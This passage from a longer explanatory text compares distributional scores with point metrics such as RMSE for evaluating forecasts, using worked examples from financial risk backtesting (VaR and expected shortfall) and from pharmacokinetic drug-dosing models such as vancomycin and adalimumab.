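Forecasts of real returns are harder to judge because nobody knows the true distribution. *Comparing and evaluating Bayesian predictive distributions of asset returns* (Geweke and Amisano, 2010) compares five models of daily returns on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, from 1976 through 2005. It ranks the models by predictive likelihood, the joint density that each model gave to the returns before they occurred, which is equivalent to the total logarithmic score. It also checks each model with the probability integral transform. The two methods revealed different strengths and weaknesses in the models, because predictive likelihood ranks models without showing whether the best one fits well, while the transform can expose a bad fit but gives no ranking.

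Exchange rates allow a direct comparison of RMSE with distributional scores. In 1983 the economists Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff found that economic models did not systematically beat a random walk, which predicts no change. *A New Perspective of the Meese-Rogoff Puzzle* (Fan, Maneesoonthorn and Song, 2025) used monthly data on the pound and the dollar to compare seven economic models with a random walk whose spread changed over time. The economic models were based on variables such as interest rates, the money supply and commodity prices, and the comparison covered 200 months from November 2000 to June 2017.

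Some of their results for forecasts one month ahead are below. Each figure compares a model with the random walk, and lower is better.

| Model | RMSE ratio | Difference in CRPS | Difference in total logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monetary model, fitted to all past data | 1.0000 | +0.005 | +27.9 |
| Monetary model, fitted to the last 100 months | 1.0002 | +0.005 | +4.0 |
| Copper-price model, fitted to all past data | 0.987 | −0.006 | +26.0 |
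| Copper-price model, fitted to the last 100 months | 0.987 | −0.005 | +0.6 |

The monetary model, which uses money supply and output, has the same RMSE as the random walk to four decimal places. But its total logarithmic score over the 200 months is 27.9 worse, which means that in a typical month it gave the outcome a density about 13% lower than the random walk did. The difference in CRPS is very small relative to the random walk's 0.523. The copper-price model beats the random walk on both RMSE and CRPS but has a much worse logarithmic score.

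Fitting the models to only the last 100 months barely changes their RMSE but removes most of the loss in logarithmic score. The loss therefore probably comes from the forecast spread, since a spread estimated from a long history adapts slowly when markets become calmer or more turbulent. The total loss does not show whether the monetary model did worse steadily or mainly in a few extreme months, such as those of the 2008 financial crisis.

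The monetary model fitted to all past data had a much worse logarithmic score than the random walk, but its tails were more accurate on average. Ideally, 10% of outcomes lie above the 0.9 quantile and 10% below the 0.1 quantile. The shares were 8.5% and 7.0% for the monetary model, and 4.5% and 3.5% for the random walk. A forecast can have accurate tails on average and still score badly if its spread is roughly right over the whole record but wrong in particular months.

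### Economic growth, inflation and interest rates

Central banks care about the spread of economic forecasts because they publish ranges for inflation and growth. U.S. growth and inflation became much steadier in the mid-1980s (the Great Moderation), then more volatile again before and during the 2007–2009 recession. A model with a constant spread, fitted to data from the 1970s, will give ranges that are too wide for the 1990s.

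In *Real-Time Density Forecasts from VARs with Stochastic Volatility*, Clark (2009; journal version 2011) compared models with a constant spread to versions with stochastic volatility, which lets the spread drift from quarter to quarter. The models forecast US growth, unemployment, inflation and the federal funds rate, the central bank's main interest rate, for 1985 to 2008. Each forecast used only the data available at the time, before later revisions.

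The results below are for 70% intervals one quarter ahead, and each range covers the four variables. The "joint model" predicts each variable from recent values of all four, using the latest 20 years of data.

| Model | Outcomes inside the interval, constant spread | Outcomes inside the interval, changing spread |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each variable | 86–95% | 65–73% |
| Joint model | 74–91% | 71–79% |

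The constant-spread models mostly gave intervals that were far too wide, and letting the spread change over time corrected most of the error. In the version of Clark's joint models fitted to all past data, stochastic volatility also cut the one-quarter RMSE by 7% for growth and 16% for the federal funds rate, so these models are not a clean example of forecasts that tie on RMSE. The RMSE probably fell because the method gives less weight to volatile quarters when it estimates how the variables affect each other, which improves its estimate of the mean. An evaluator who looked only at RMSE would have preferred the same models, but would not have learned that the constant-spread intervals were too wide.

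Clark also shows that an interval can have the right coverage by accident. For the federal funds rate two years ahead, 29.5% of outcomes fell outside one constant-spread model's 70% intervals, close to the intended 30%. But 27.3% fell below the interval and only 2.2% above it. The model's forecasts were 1.25 percentage points too high on average, and its intervals were probably also too wide.

### Artificial markets

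It is hard to tell from real data why one model beats another, so Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FinStressTS*, built 30 artificial markets in which they controlled how returns behave. Some have volatility clusters, and others have sudden jumps or abrupt regime changes. Each market has 50 series of 2,000 steps, and the models forecast one step ahead. Sun and colleagues scored one set of models on point forecasts and another on forecast distributions.

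In the market where volatility has a long memory, eight of the eleven point models had an average absolute error between 0.790 and 0.813 times the standard deviation of returns. Always forecasting the mean of a normal variable would give 0.798, so these models seem to have captured very little predictable variation in the mean.

The six probabilistic models varied much more, with normalized CRPS from 0.73 to 1.10. The team scored their forecasts of the total return across the 50 series and divided CRPS by the average size of that total. A forecaster who stated zero with certainty would score exactly 1. If the total is normal and its mean is unpredictable, a forecaster who always knew the true spread would score 1/√2, or 0.71. The best model was therefore close to ideal, while three of the six did worse than a certain forecast of zero. Because the two tasks used different models and different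 targets, these results don't show that models with equal point accuracy differ on CRPS, but they do show that forecasts of the spread can vary in quality much more than forecasts of the mean.

DeepAR, a probabilistic neural network, had the best CRPS in 24 of the 30 markets. It outputs a normal distribution with a new standard deviation at each step, which suits markets where volatility clusters. TSFlow, which can represent distributions of almost any shape, did better in some markets with regime changes or long inactive periods. The more flexible models needed two to three times as much data to become competitive.

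### Value-at-risk and expected shortfall as decisions

Banks hold capital to absorb losses. Holding extra capital costs a little every day, while running short is rare and very expensive. By the cost-ratio rule from the last section, a bank for which a unit of shortage costs 99 times as much as a unit of surplus should hold capital equal to the 0.99 quantile of its losses, which is the 99% VaR.

VaR does not depend on the size of losses beyond it. It can also make diversification appear to increase risk. A loan with a 0.7% chance of losing 100 has a 99% VaR of 0, but two such independent loans have a 1.4% chance of at least one default, so their joint VaR is 100. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (Brehmer, 2017) calls this lack of "coherence" VaR's major drawback.

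Expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days (for example, the worst 2.5%), avoids both problems. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, proposed replacing 99% VaR with expected shortfall at the 97.5% level. For a normal distribution the two are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations respectively, but with heavy tails expected shortfall is larger.

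Expected shortfall also has a meaning in terms of costs. Suppose each unit of capital costs 1, and each unit of loss beyond the capital costs 40. If L is the loss and v the capital, the expected cost is

v + 40 E max(L − v, 0)

Each unit of shortage costs 40 but saves 1 on capital, for a net cost of 39, and each unit of surplus costs 1. By the same rule, the best v is therefore the 39/40 quantile, which is the 97.5% VaR. With this choice, the second term is the average excess over VaR on the worst 2.5% of days, so the total cost is the expected shortfall.

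### Counting the days when losses exceed VaR

Regulators backtest a bank's VaR by comparing past forecasts with the losses that followed. Under the Basel approach, they count how often the loss exceeded the 99% VaR over 250 trading days, about a year. A correct model should average 2.5 exceedances. Up to four put the bank in a green zone, five to nine in a yellow zone, and ten or more in a red zone.

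Counting the days when losses exceed VaR cannot reliably detect a forecast that fails on turbulent days. If turbulent days arrive at random in the two-state example, the constant forecaster with a VaR of 3.12% would land in the green zone in 64% of years. Another forecaster who also couldn't tell which kind of day was coming could use the 0.99 quantile of losses over all days, which is 3.85%. Losses would exceed this on 1% of days, so this forecaster would land in the green zone in 89% of years, as often as the one who always knows the kind of day. Yet losses would exceed 3.85% on one in ten turbulent days and almost never on calm days.

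Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, show this with the simulation that introduced the ideal and climatological forecasters. Losses exceed each forecaster's VaR on exactly 1% of days, so a test that counts these exceedances passes both equally often. A bank that used the climatological forecast, which is the same every day, would therefore usually pass, even if the regulator had a much better model.

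According to Nolde and Ziegel (2016), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, traditional tests can also give banks the wrong incentive, because trying to do well on the test statistic does not necessarily make a bank's forecasts more accurate. A model that passes may still be incorrect, since a pass means only that the test produced too little evidence to reject it.

### Why expected shortfall needs VaR

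A regulator could compare VaR forecasts by pinball loss, since VaR is a quantile. Expected shortfall forecasts are harder to compare because expected shortfall, like the variance, has no strictly consistent scoring function of its own.

One portfolio loses 2 every day, so its expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days, is 2. Another loses 4 on 1.25% of days and nothing on the rest. Half of its worst 2.5% of days have a loss of 4 and half have no loss, so its expected shortfall is also 2. If a coin toss decides which portfolio the bank holds, the bank has a 0.625% chance of losing 4 and a 50% chance of losing 2. A quarter of its worst 2.5% of days then have a loss of 4 and the rest have a loss of 2, so its expected shortfall is 2.5.

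If a strictly consistent scoring function for expected shortfall existed, a report of 2 would have the best expected score for each portfolio. A report's expected score under the coin toss is the average of its expected scores for the two portfolios, so 2 would also be the best report there, but the true expected shortfall is 2.5. Therefore, no such scoring function exists.

Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, found the way around it, which is to ask for VaR and expected shortfall together. They proved that the pair has strictly consistent scoring functions under mild conditions. One of them, for the 97.5% level and positive forecasts of expected shortfall, is

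S(v, e, L) = log e + W/e, where W = v + 40 max(L − v, 0)

Here v is the stated VaR, e the stated expected shortfall and L the loss. W is the cost of holding capital v, as in the decision above. For any e, the expected score is lowest when v is the true VaR, because that minimizes the expected value of W. That minimum is the true expected shortfall, ES, so the expected score becomes log e + ES/e. This is lowest when e equals ES, where its derivative, 1/e − ES/e², is zero. The forecaster therefore does best by reporting both numbers truthfully.

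In the two-state example, the forecaster who knows which kind of day it is has an expected score of 1.96, compared with 2.40 for the constant forecaster. Forecasts of expected shortfall can be compared if each forecaster also reports one extra number.

Expectiles are another option. The τ-expectile is the level x at which τ times the average excess above x equals (1 − τ) times the average gap below it. Nolde and Ziegel note that expectiles are the only risk measures that are both coherent and possible to score on their own. For a normal distribution, the expectile at τ = 0.99855 is about equal to the 99% VaR.

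### Comparative backtests

With a consistent score, a regulator can test whether a bank's model is better than a standard one. Fissler and colleagues propose dividing the difference between the two models' average scores by its standard error to test whether it could be due to chance. The bank lands in the green zone if its model is significantly better and in the red zone if it is significantly worse. In between, the regulator could either accept the bank's model unless someone shows that it is worse, or reject it unless the bank shows that it is better. Fissler and colleagues compare the stricter rule to the approval of new medicines, where a company often has to show that its drug is superior to an alternative.

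In 10,000 simulations of 250 trading days each, the bank used the ideal forecast and the regulator's standard model used the climatological one. The comparative test of VaR and expected shortfall put the bank in the green zone 87% of the time, and the traditional VaR test did so 89% of the time. With the two models swapped, the traditional tests accepted the bank's simplistic model, while the comparative tests could take into account that the standard model was better.

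The simulation makes the comparison easy, since both forecasters are calibrated and one has all the other's information and more. In practice, both models will usually be wrong, and their ranking can then depend on which of the many consistent scores the regulator picks. Fissler and colleagues acknowledge that this choice is open. They would replace traditional tests with comparative ones, while Nolde and Ziegel argue for using both. Using both seems sensible, because a comparative test cannot show that both models are bad.

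### Where a point metric is enough

One objection to scoring distributions of returns is that risk managers could ask for a forecast of the variance and score that instead. If returns have mean 0, the variance is the mean of the squared return, so squared error and QLIKE, the two metrics for the mean described earlier, can both score this forecast. Both use the squared return as a proxy for the variance, which nobody can observe.

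In the two-state example, RMSE distinguishes the two forecasters when it compares variance forecasts with squared returns. The forecaster who knows the kind of day has an RMSE of 4.24, and the constant forecaster has 4.87. RMSE did not distinguish them when applied to returns because the mean return was the same every day.

QLIKE does even better. If r is the return and v the stated variance, the logarithmic score of a normal forecast with mean 0 is

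½ log(2π) + ½ log v + r²/(2v)

QLIKE for the squared return is r²/v + log v − log r² − 1. If every forecast is a normal distribution with mean 0, the logarithmic score is exactly half of this, apart from terms that do not depend on the forecast. QLIKE is a point metric on squared returns, but it therefore ranks these forecasts the same way as the logarithmic score of the whole distribution. The expected gap between the two forecasters is 0.37 per day on QLIKE and 0.18 on the logarithmic score.

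The equivalence no longer holds when forecasts differ in shape. Suppose returns follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom and a standard deviation of 1, and a forecaster predicts a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. The predicted variance is correct, so no other variance forecast has a better expected QLIKE. But losses exceed the forecaster's 99% VaR on 1.4% of days instead of 1%, and the predicted 97.5% expected shortfall is 2.34 when the true one is 2.91. A bank that set its capital based on this expected shortfall would hold about a fifth too little.

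### Small gains and calm periods

Better models of the distribution do not always produce large gains. Geweke and Amisano (2011), in *Hierarchical Markov Normal Mixture Models with Applications to Financial Asset Returns*, compared a flexible model with established volatility models on stocks, a currency and bonds, and found that it did about as well as its competitors on bond returns. Fan and colleagues also developed a method that lets the influence of each economic variable change over time or disappear. For one-month forecasts over 200 months, it improved the total logarithmic score over the random walk by 2.2 to 3.8, depending on the economic model. They treat a gain above 3 as strong evidence, and only two of the seven models exceeded that at this horizon. Few of their individual tests found a significant difference in RMSE. A joint test over all models and horizons found one, but its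 84 comparisons share the same exchange-rate data, so they are far from independent.

Large neural networks trained on many kinds of data have not clearly changed this. In preliminary experiments reported in *Delphyne* (Ding, Mittal and Gopal, 2025), such models were not significantly better at risk analysis than GARCH, a volatility model from the 1980s. Like the rule in Gneiting's simulated contest, GARCH raises the next day's variance after a large move. Ding and colleagues do report better results on financial tasks from their own model, which they trained partly on financial data.

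The size of the gain also depends on the test period. In the two-state example, a forecaster who always states a standard deviation of 1% does as well on every score as one who knows whether each day is calm or turbulent, as long as the market stays calm. On each turbulent day, the first forecaster's expected logarithmic score is 2.9 worse. A comparison over a calm year would show no benefit from modelling volatility, while one that included a crisis might show a very large benefit that came from a few weeks of data.

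## Evidence from pharmacology: predicted drug exposure and the risk of harm

Too little of an antibiotic leaves the infection untreated, and too much can injure the patient. A drug's therapeutic window is the range of exposure high enough to treat the patient but low enough not to injure them. For some drugs, this window is so narrow that giving everyone the same standard dose puts many patients outside it.

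Pharmacologists forecast exposure with population pharmacokinetic models, which describe how the level of a drug in the blood rises and falls after a dose and how much this varies between patients. Vučićević (2026) explains in *Population Pharmacokinetic Models at the Forefront of Precision Dosing* that characteristics such as age, body size and organ function account for part of the variation. A statistical distribution describes the rest. In therapeutic drug monitoring, doctors measure the drug in a patient's blood and adjust the dose. Bayesian forecasting starts from the model's distribution for similar patients and updates it with these measurements.

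### Two models for one vancomycin dose

Vancomycin is an antibiotic for serious infections, and too much of it can damage the kidneys. Doctors express exposure as the area under the curve (AUC) of blood concentration against time over 24 hours. A patient whose level averages 20 mg/L through the day has an AUC of 480 mg·h/L. Tong, Hughes and Keizer (2022), in *Comparing full Bayesian estimation to maximum a posteriori (MAP) Bayesian estimation*, use a target of 400 to 600 from a 2020 guideline.

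Suppose two models both predict an AUC of 500 for every patient in a group on the same dose. Both predict a normal distribution, but the overconfident model gives a standard deviation of 50 and the calibrated model gives 200, which is the actual standard deviation of the patients' exposures. This example is an illustration, not dosing advice.

| | Overconfident model | Calibrated model |
|---|---|---|
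| RMSE | 200 | 200 |
| MAE | 160 | 160 |
| Stated chance of an AUC above 600 | 2% | 31% |
| Stated chance of an AUC below 400 | 2% | 31% |
| Patients with an AUC above 600 | 31% | 31% |
| Expected CRPS | 136 | 113 |
| Expected logarithmic score | 12.8 | 6.7 |

A doctor who relies on the overconfident model expects 95% of these patients to be in the target range, but only 38% are. With the calibrated model, the doctor can see that the dose may well miss that range in any one patient, which is a good reason to take a blood sample early.

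Once doctors take that sample, the two models no longer have the same RMSE. Suppose the sample gives an estimate of the patient's AUC with a standard error of 100. Bayesian forecasting averages the prediction and the measurement, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller variance. The measurement gets a weight of 200²/(200² + 100²), or 0.8, with the calibrated model and 50²/(50² + 100²), or 0.2, with the overconfident one. If the estimate from the sample is 750, the calibrated model's forecast moves to 700, with an 87% chance that the AUC exceeds 600. The overconfident model's forecast moves only to 550, with a 13% chance.

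Over many patients, the updated forecasts have an RMSE of 89 with the calibrated model and 161 with the overconfident one. Using the measurement alone gives an RMSE of 100, so the overconfident model makes the forecasts worse than using no model. A wrong spread can therefore affect RMSE, but only in forecasts that combine the model with a patient's measurements.

### Bias, precision and acceptability limits

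Pharmacologists have long judged their models mainly by point predictions. Their usual reference, *Some Suggestions for Measuring Predictive Performance* (Sheiner and Beal, 1981), recommends using the mean prediction error to measure bias and the mean squared error to measure precision. The sign of the mean error shows whether a model tends to predict too high or too low. The mean squared error is the squared mean error plus the variance of the errors.

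In *Unlocking the Potential of Population Pharmacokinetic Models of Adalimumab*, Jovanović, Topić Vučenović and colleagues (2026) tested eight published models of adalimumab, an antibody drug for Crohn's disease, on 857 blood levels from 195 patients in Belgrade. When the models made predictions without any of the patients' own measurements, those by de Klaver and by Marquez-Megias had almost the same RMSE, 6.38 and 6.34 mg/L. But de Klaver's predictions were 1.79 mg/L too high on average, and Marquez-Megias's were 3.31 mg/L too low. Doctors relying on de Klaver's model would tend to give too little of the drug, and those relying on Marquez-Megias's would tend to give too much.

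None of the eight models had an RMSE below 5.65 mg/L at this stage. The measured levels had a standard deviation of 5.69 mg/L, so always predicting their average would have done about as well.

Jovanović and colleagues also used four acceptability limits, all based on percentage errors. To meet them, a model needed a median error within 20% of zero, a median absolute error of at most 30%, at least 35% of predictions within 20% of the measured level, and at least half within 30%. None of the eight models met all four limits without the patients' own measurements, but six did with them. However, those individual predictions used all of a patient's measurements, including the one being predicted, so they don't show how well a model would forecast the next level.

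*Population pharmacokinetics of piperacillin*, a 2026 study of an antibiotic in critically ill women, applied a stricter test by using each patient's first measured drug level to forecast the second. The median absolute error was below 19.1%, compared with up to 33.4% for forecasts without the first level.

The overconfident vancomycin model meets all four limits. Its median error is 0 and its median absolute error is about 26%. About 40% of its predictions fall within 20% of the true AUC, and about 58% fall within 30%. The calibrated model has identical figures, so a hospital that chose its software by these limits could end up with the overconfident model, which puts the risk of overexposure at 2%.

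Pharmacologists also disagree about which limits to use. In *External Evaluation of Population Pharmacokinetic Models for Precision Dosing*, El Hassani and Marsot (2023) described confusion over both metrics and acceptability criteria. Their later guidance, *Guidance for External Evaluation and Selection of Population Pharmacokinetic Models* (2025), recommends testing models both by comparing predictions with measurements and by using simulations from the model.

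### Checks on the whole distribution

The most common simulation-based test is the visual predictive check. An evaluator uses the model to simulate a study many times, with the same doses and sampling times, and plots the range of the simulated quantiles at each time, for example the 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 quantiles. If the quantiles of the real measurements stay inside these ranges, the model reproduces both the typical course and the spread. The check can reveal that drug levels vary more than the model implies long after a dose, which RMSE cannot show. But evaluators judge the plot by eye, and the check treats measurements from the same patient as unrelated.

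*Multivariate Exact Discrepancy* (Baklouti, Comets and colleagues, 2023) includes an example in which a typical patient given a dose of 100 has a drug level of 2.02 at hour 39 and 0.0050 at hour 99. One patient's levels are 1.22 and 0.011. I estimate from the model's spread that these values are at roughly the 30th and 64th percentiles, so each is unremarkable on its own.

It is nearly impossible for one patient to have both the low level at hour 39 and the high level at hour 99, because the first suggests that the patient clears the drug quickly and the second suggests that the patient clears it slowly.

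Normalised prediction distribution errors are designed to account for this dependence. The method first removes the correlation between a patient's measurements, then finds the percentile of each measurement within the model's simulated levels (the probability integral transform), and finally converts the percentiles to a normal scale. If the model is right, the results follow a standard normal distribution. A mean away from 0 indicates bias, and a variance above 1 indicates that the model's spread is too small.

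All eight adalimumab models failed this test, including the six that met the limits for individual predictions. Jovanović and colleagues conclude that the models are unsuitable for simulating "what if" dosing scenarios in a population. The two results concern different predictions, because the individual predictions had already been adapted to each patient. With 857 measurements, a statistical test can detect departures too small to matter to a doctor.

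Baklouti and colleagues point out that the method's removal of correlation makes measurements independent only if they jointly follow a normal distribution, which they do not in these nonlinear models. Their alternative simulates whole patient profiles and calculates the share that are more extreme than the real one. This gives one probability per patient, and these probabilities should be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 if the model is right. They have tried it only on simulated examples and call for validation on a larger scale.

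None of these checks directly rewards sharpness. A model that ignores kidney function could pass them if its spread were wide enough to cover the resulting differences between patients, much as the climatological forecaster passed its calibration test. Craig, Sale and Nieforth (2026), in *Quantitative Predictive Check (QPC)*, address this by turning the visual check into a single number, where lower is better. It has five parts:

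- how many observed quantiles fall inside the simulated bands
- how far the observed median is from the simulated one
- whether that gap drifts over time
- how wide the bands are
- an interval score

In their simulations, models with inflated variability looked acceptable on the graph but had worse QPC scores.

Users choose the weights of the five parts, and their choice can undo the benefit of including a proper score. A 90% interval score already penalizes width. Adding a second, equal width penalty would make the best-scoring interval one that holds only 80% of outcomes, because the narrower interval would improve the score even though misses doubled from 10% to 20%. The coverage part counteracts this, so the net effect depends on the weights.

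### The most probable patient and the full posterior

A patient's measurements never determine exactly how that patient's body handles a drug. They leave a posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible set of patient parameters, such as clearance, the volume of blood that the body clears of the drug per hour. Most dosing software keeps only the peak of this distribution, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. For a model with one patient-specific parameter, the software minimises

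Σ [log σⱼ² + (yⱼ − fⱼ)²/σⱼ²] + η²/ω²

Here yⱼ is a measured level, fⱼ is the level predicted by a candidate parameter value, and σⱼ is the standard deviation of the measurement error. The last term penalizes a candidate for its distance η from the typical patient, relative to the spread ω between patients. *Free and Open-Source Posologyr Software for Bayesian Dose Individualization* (2022) gives the general form and notes that the MAP estimate does not necessarily predict the most probable outcome.

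Exposure is not a linear function of the parameters, because with steady dosing, daily AUC is the daily dose divided by clearance. Suppose a patient receives 2,000 mg of vancomycin a day, and the posterior for clearance is lognormal, with a median of 4 litres per hour and a standard deviation of 0.4 on the log scale. Software that finds the peak of the posterior for log clearance gets a clearance of 4 and predicts an AUC of 500. Software that finds the peak for clearance itself gets 3.41 and predicts 587. The most probable AUC is 426. All three AUCs come from the same distribution, but none of them shows that the AUC has a 32% chance of exceeding 600 and a 29% chance of falling below 400.

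Chemotherapy often causes neutropenia, a shortage of the white blood cells that fight bacteria. Doctors grade it from 0 to 4. Grade 4 exposes patients to life-threatening infections, while grade 0 suggests that the dose was too low to work well. *Bayesian data assimilation to support informed decision-making in individualized chemotherapy* (Maier, Hartung and colleagues, 2020) compared forecasts based on maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimates with methods that estimate the full posterior, and concluded that MAP estimates do not quantify the risk of either toxicity or ineffective treatment.

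*Quantifying the uncertainty*, a 2019 conference abstract on this work, describes combining models from clinical studies of two cancer drugs, docetaxel and paclitaxel, with simulated patient data. The full posterior gave the probability of each neutropenia grade and of each possible recovery day. Replacing it with a normal approximation could understate the risk of severe neutropenia.

In another abstract, on paclitaxel, Maier reports that MAP estimation and a particle filter had comparable RMSEs, as in the vancomycin example. This held both for the patient parameters and for outcomes such as the neutropenia grade, but only the particle filter gave probabilities. A particle filter represents the posterior as a weighted sample of possible patients and reweights it after each new measurement. In the 2019 abstract, however, the full-posterior methods were more accurate than MAP estimation even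 as point forecasts, so the gap in point accuracy probably depends on the quantity and the data.

Tong and colleagues tested whether software could keep the MAP estimate and add a spread around it. They simulated patients in three situations and compared two such shortcuts with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples from the full posterior. The delta method uses a linear approximation, and the other shortcut draws simulated parameters from a normal distribution around the estimate. The figures are median probabilities of reaching the target.

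| Target | Full posterior | MAP with simulated spread | MAP with delta method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vancomycin, AUC of 400–600 | 73.8% | 72.5% | 31.9% |
| Voriconazole, lowest level above 1 mg/L | 76% | 100% | 100% |

For vancomycin, whose model is linear, the simulated spread was almost as good as the full posterior. For voriconazole, an antifungal drug with a nonlinear model, both shortcuts made the typical patient look certain to reach the target, while the full posterior gave about a one in four chance of missing it. In the third situation, chemotherapy, Tong and colleagues accepted a risk of severe neutropenia of up to 10%. Under that rule, the full posterior would have led to a lower dose than the MAP estimate for 12.5% of the simulated patients. These figures show how far the shortcuts depart from the full posterior, but they are not evidence about real patients, for whom the model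 may be wrong.

Maier (2021), *Bayesian data assimilation and reinforcement learning for model-informed precision dosing in oncology*, also tested dosing strategies in a simulation that followed the design of a clinical trial of paclitaxel. The new strategies substantially reduced both grade 4 and grade 0 neutropenia compared with existing approaches. Some of them also used reinforcement learning to plan several doses ahead, so the improvement may not be due entirely to using the full posterior.

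A larger simulated trial is also inconclusive. In *Simulating clinical trials for model-informed precision dosing*, Augustin, Lambert and colleagues (2023) tested three ways of dosing warfarin, which prevents blood clots but can cause bleeding. They used each method to treat the same 1,000 simulated patients for 19 days, aiming for a clotting measure of 2.5.

| Method | Patients in the therapeutic range at the end | Median time in range |
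|---|---|---|
| Pharmacological model with Bayesian updating | 75.1% | 74% |
| Deep reinforcement learning | 65.8% | 68% |
| Neural network regression | 47.0% | 45% |

The best-performing method sampled from the full posterior, but it was not compared with the same model using a MAP estimate. The regression used only age and genes, while the other two methods also used daily measurements, so the extra data explain much of the gap, rather than the form of the forecast. Augustin and colleagues also chose doses by minimising squared error from the target, which penalises overshooting and undershooting equally.

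### From exposure to harm

A calibrated forecast of exposure does not by itself give the risk of harm, because the link between the two is also uncertain. *Uncertainty undermines the validity of antimicrobial pharmacodynamics* (Woodward, 2026) shows this for antibiotics. Doctors judge exposure relative to the minimum inhibitory concentration (MIC), the lowest concentration that stops visible bacterial growth in a laboratory test. Laboratories usually test concentrations that double at each step, so a reading of 2 mg/L means the true value probably lies between 1 and 2. If a patient's vancomycin AUC is exactly 200, dividing by the reading gives a ratio of 100 hours. Allowing for the doubling steps gives a median of 141 hours and a 95% range of about 99 to 203.

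The target for this ratio is also an estimate. Woodward simulated 200 vancomycin patients whose chance of successful treatment rose smoothly with the ratio, from 38% at 400 to 45% at 600, with no threshold. A popular method for setting targets splits patients into two groups at the ratio where the groups' outcomes differ most, and it put the threshold at 296. When Woodward repeated the calculation on 2,000 resamples of the data, about half gave 296 or 297, but 190 gave 407 and 88 gave 531.

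This uncertainty also affects individual doses. Woodward simulated two patients on the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, each with two blood samples, and calculated the dose each needed. The plausible doses spanned about a factor of two when the target was fixed and several doublings when it was uncertain. Better-scoring exposure forecasts would not have reduced the larger part of the uncertainty, which came from the target. Reducing that part would take better data on how patients respond.

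Larger studies do not necessarily narrow an exposure forecast. In Woodward's simulations of the antibiotic amikacin, the predicted range for a new patient was about as wide after a study of 100 patients as after one of 25, because most of the width came from real differences between people. A sample from the new patient does narrow the range.

### Penalties that depend on the direction of the error

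Some researchers keep a point metric but weight errors by their clinical risk. In diabetes care, a forecast of 90 mg/dL when blood glucose is 60 hides a dangerous low, while an error of the same size in the normal range may make no difference. Del Favero, Facchinetti and Cobelli (2012), in *A Glucose-Specific Metric to Assess Predictors and Identify Models*, multiply squared error by a penalty that grows when a forecast is too high during low glucose or too low during high glucose. They compared two real prediction profiles. The clinically worse one had the lower squared error, but the less risky one scored better on the glucose-specific metric. Models fitted with the new metric were also more accurate at dangerous glucose levels.

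The best single forecast depends on how errors are penalised. Suppose glucose is equally likely to be 60 or 140. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the mean, 100. If overestimating the low value is penalised three times as heavily, the best forecast minimises 3(x − 60)² + (x − 140)², which gives x = 80. A user who wants an early warning may prefer 80, but someone who reads it as the expected glucose will be misled.

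Researchers looking for the highest safe dose of a new drug face a similar choice after every few patients. They set a target, such as a 30% chance of a serious side effect, and traditionally give the next patients the dose whose estimated chance is closest to it in squared distance. *Improving safety of the continual reassessment method via a modified allocation rule* (Mozgunov and Jaki, 2019) gives an example where two doses tie under this rule. Ten patients have received each dose, and two had serious side effects at the lower dose and four at the higher one, so the estimates of 20% and 40% are equally far from 30%.

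The distributions are not equally worrying. Using the ones in the paper, the chance that the true risk exceeds 30% is about 20% for the lower dose and 73% for the higher one. An established design called escalation with overdose control uses this information. If p is the true risk and γ the target, its penalty is

α (γ − p) if p is below γ

(1 − α)(p − γ) if p is above γ

averaged over the uncertainty in p. This has the form of pinball loss, and with α at 0.25, excess risk costs three times as much as caution. The lower dose then has an expected penalty of 0.043 and the higher one 0.096, so the tie disappears.

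That design tends to settle on doses that are too low, so Mozgunov and Jaki propose a different penalty:

(p − γ)² / (p^a (1 − p)^(2 − a))

A smaller value of a makes the rule more cautious. In simulated trials of 30 patients and six doses, an average of 6.24 patients per trial had serious side effects with a at 0.3, against 7.03 under the squared-distance rule. Average accuracy in finding the right dose was about the same, at 0.74 against 0.73 on an index where higher is better. When the right dose was the highest one, the cautious rule was less accurate, at 0.79 against 0.81. In a second set of simulations, a still more cautious setting matched escalation with overdose control on side effects, and its accuracy index was 0.15 higher.

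Mozgunov and Jaki also replayed a real trial of the cancer drug everolimus, drawing the order of the side effects at random. If the first three patients had none, both rules eventually stopped the trial as too toxic. The squared-distance rule stopped it after 21 patients, ten of whom had serious side effects, while the new rule stopped it after nine patients, four of whom did. For every other result in the first three patients, the two rules led to the same choices.

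### Why point metrics persist

Point metrics are practical in a clinic. A mean error in mg/L has the same units as the laboratory report, so a doctor can compare it directly with the width of the therapeutic window. Acceptability limits also reflect clinical judgement. For a patient with a target AUC of 500, a 20% error is roughly the distance to either edge of the vancomycin target range, so the share of errors below 20% is a reasonable summary of how often a dose will work. However, this share is an average over patients and counts overexposure and underexposure alike.

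Sparse data are a more serious obstacle. The adalimumab patients had fewer than five measurements each on average, all taken just before the next dose. When Jovanović and colleagues tried to re-estimate the best model on these data without outside information, the calculation failed. *Recommended approaches for integration of population pharmacokinetic modelling with precision dosing* (2024) describes a related limit, which is that nobody can tell from one dose's drug levels whether a patient differs from others permanently or only on that occasion. A posterior distribution from such data depends heavily on the population model, and its precise probabilities can give false confidence.

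Detecting large errors in the stated spread takes far fewer data. Suppose doctors can accurately measure the exposure of 20 patients from the vancomycin example. Under the overconfident model, the probability that three or more of them exceed an AUC of 600 is only about 1%. The true probability is about 97%, so counting those patients would almost certainly reveal the model's error. Twenty patients are too few to confirm a stated risk of one in a hundred by counting, but many dosing decisions depend on much larger risks.

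## Which distributional score to use when every forecast is imperfect

The choice of distributional score matters because the ranking of imperfect forecasts generally depends on it, as *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) notes. For example, CRPS and the logarithmic score rank the narrow and wide forecasters in opposite orders.

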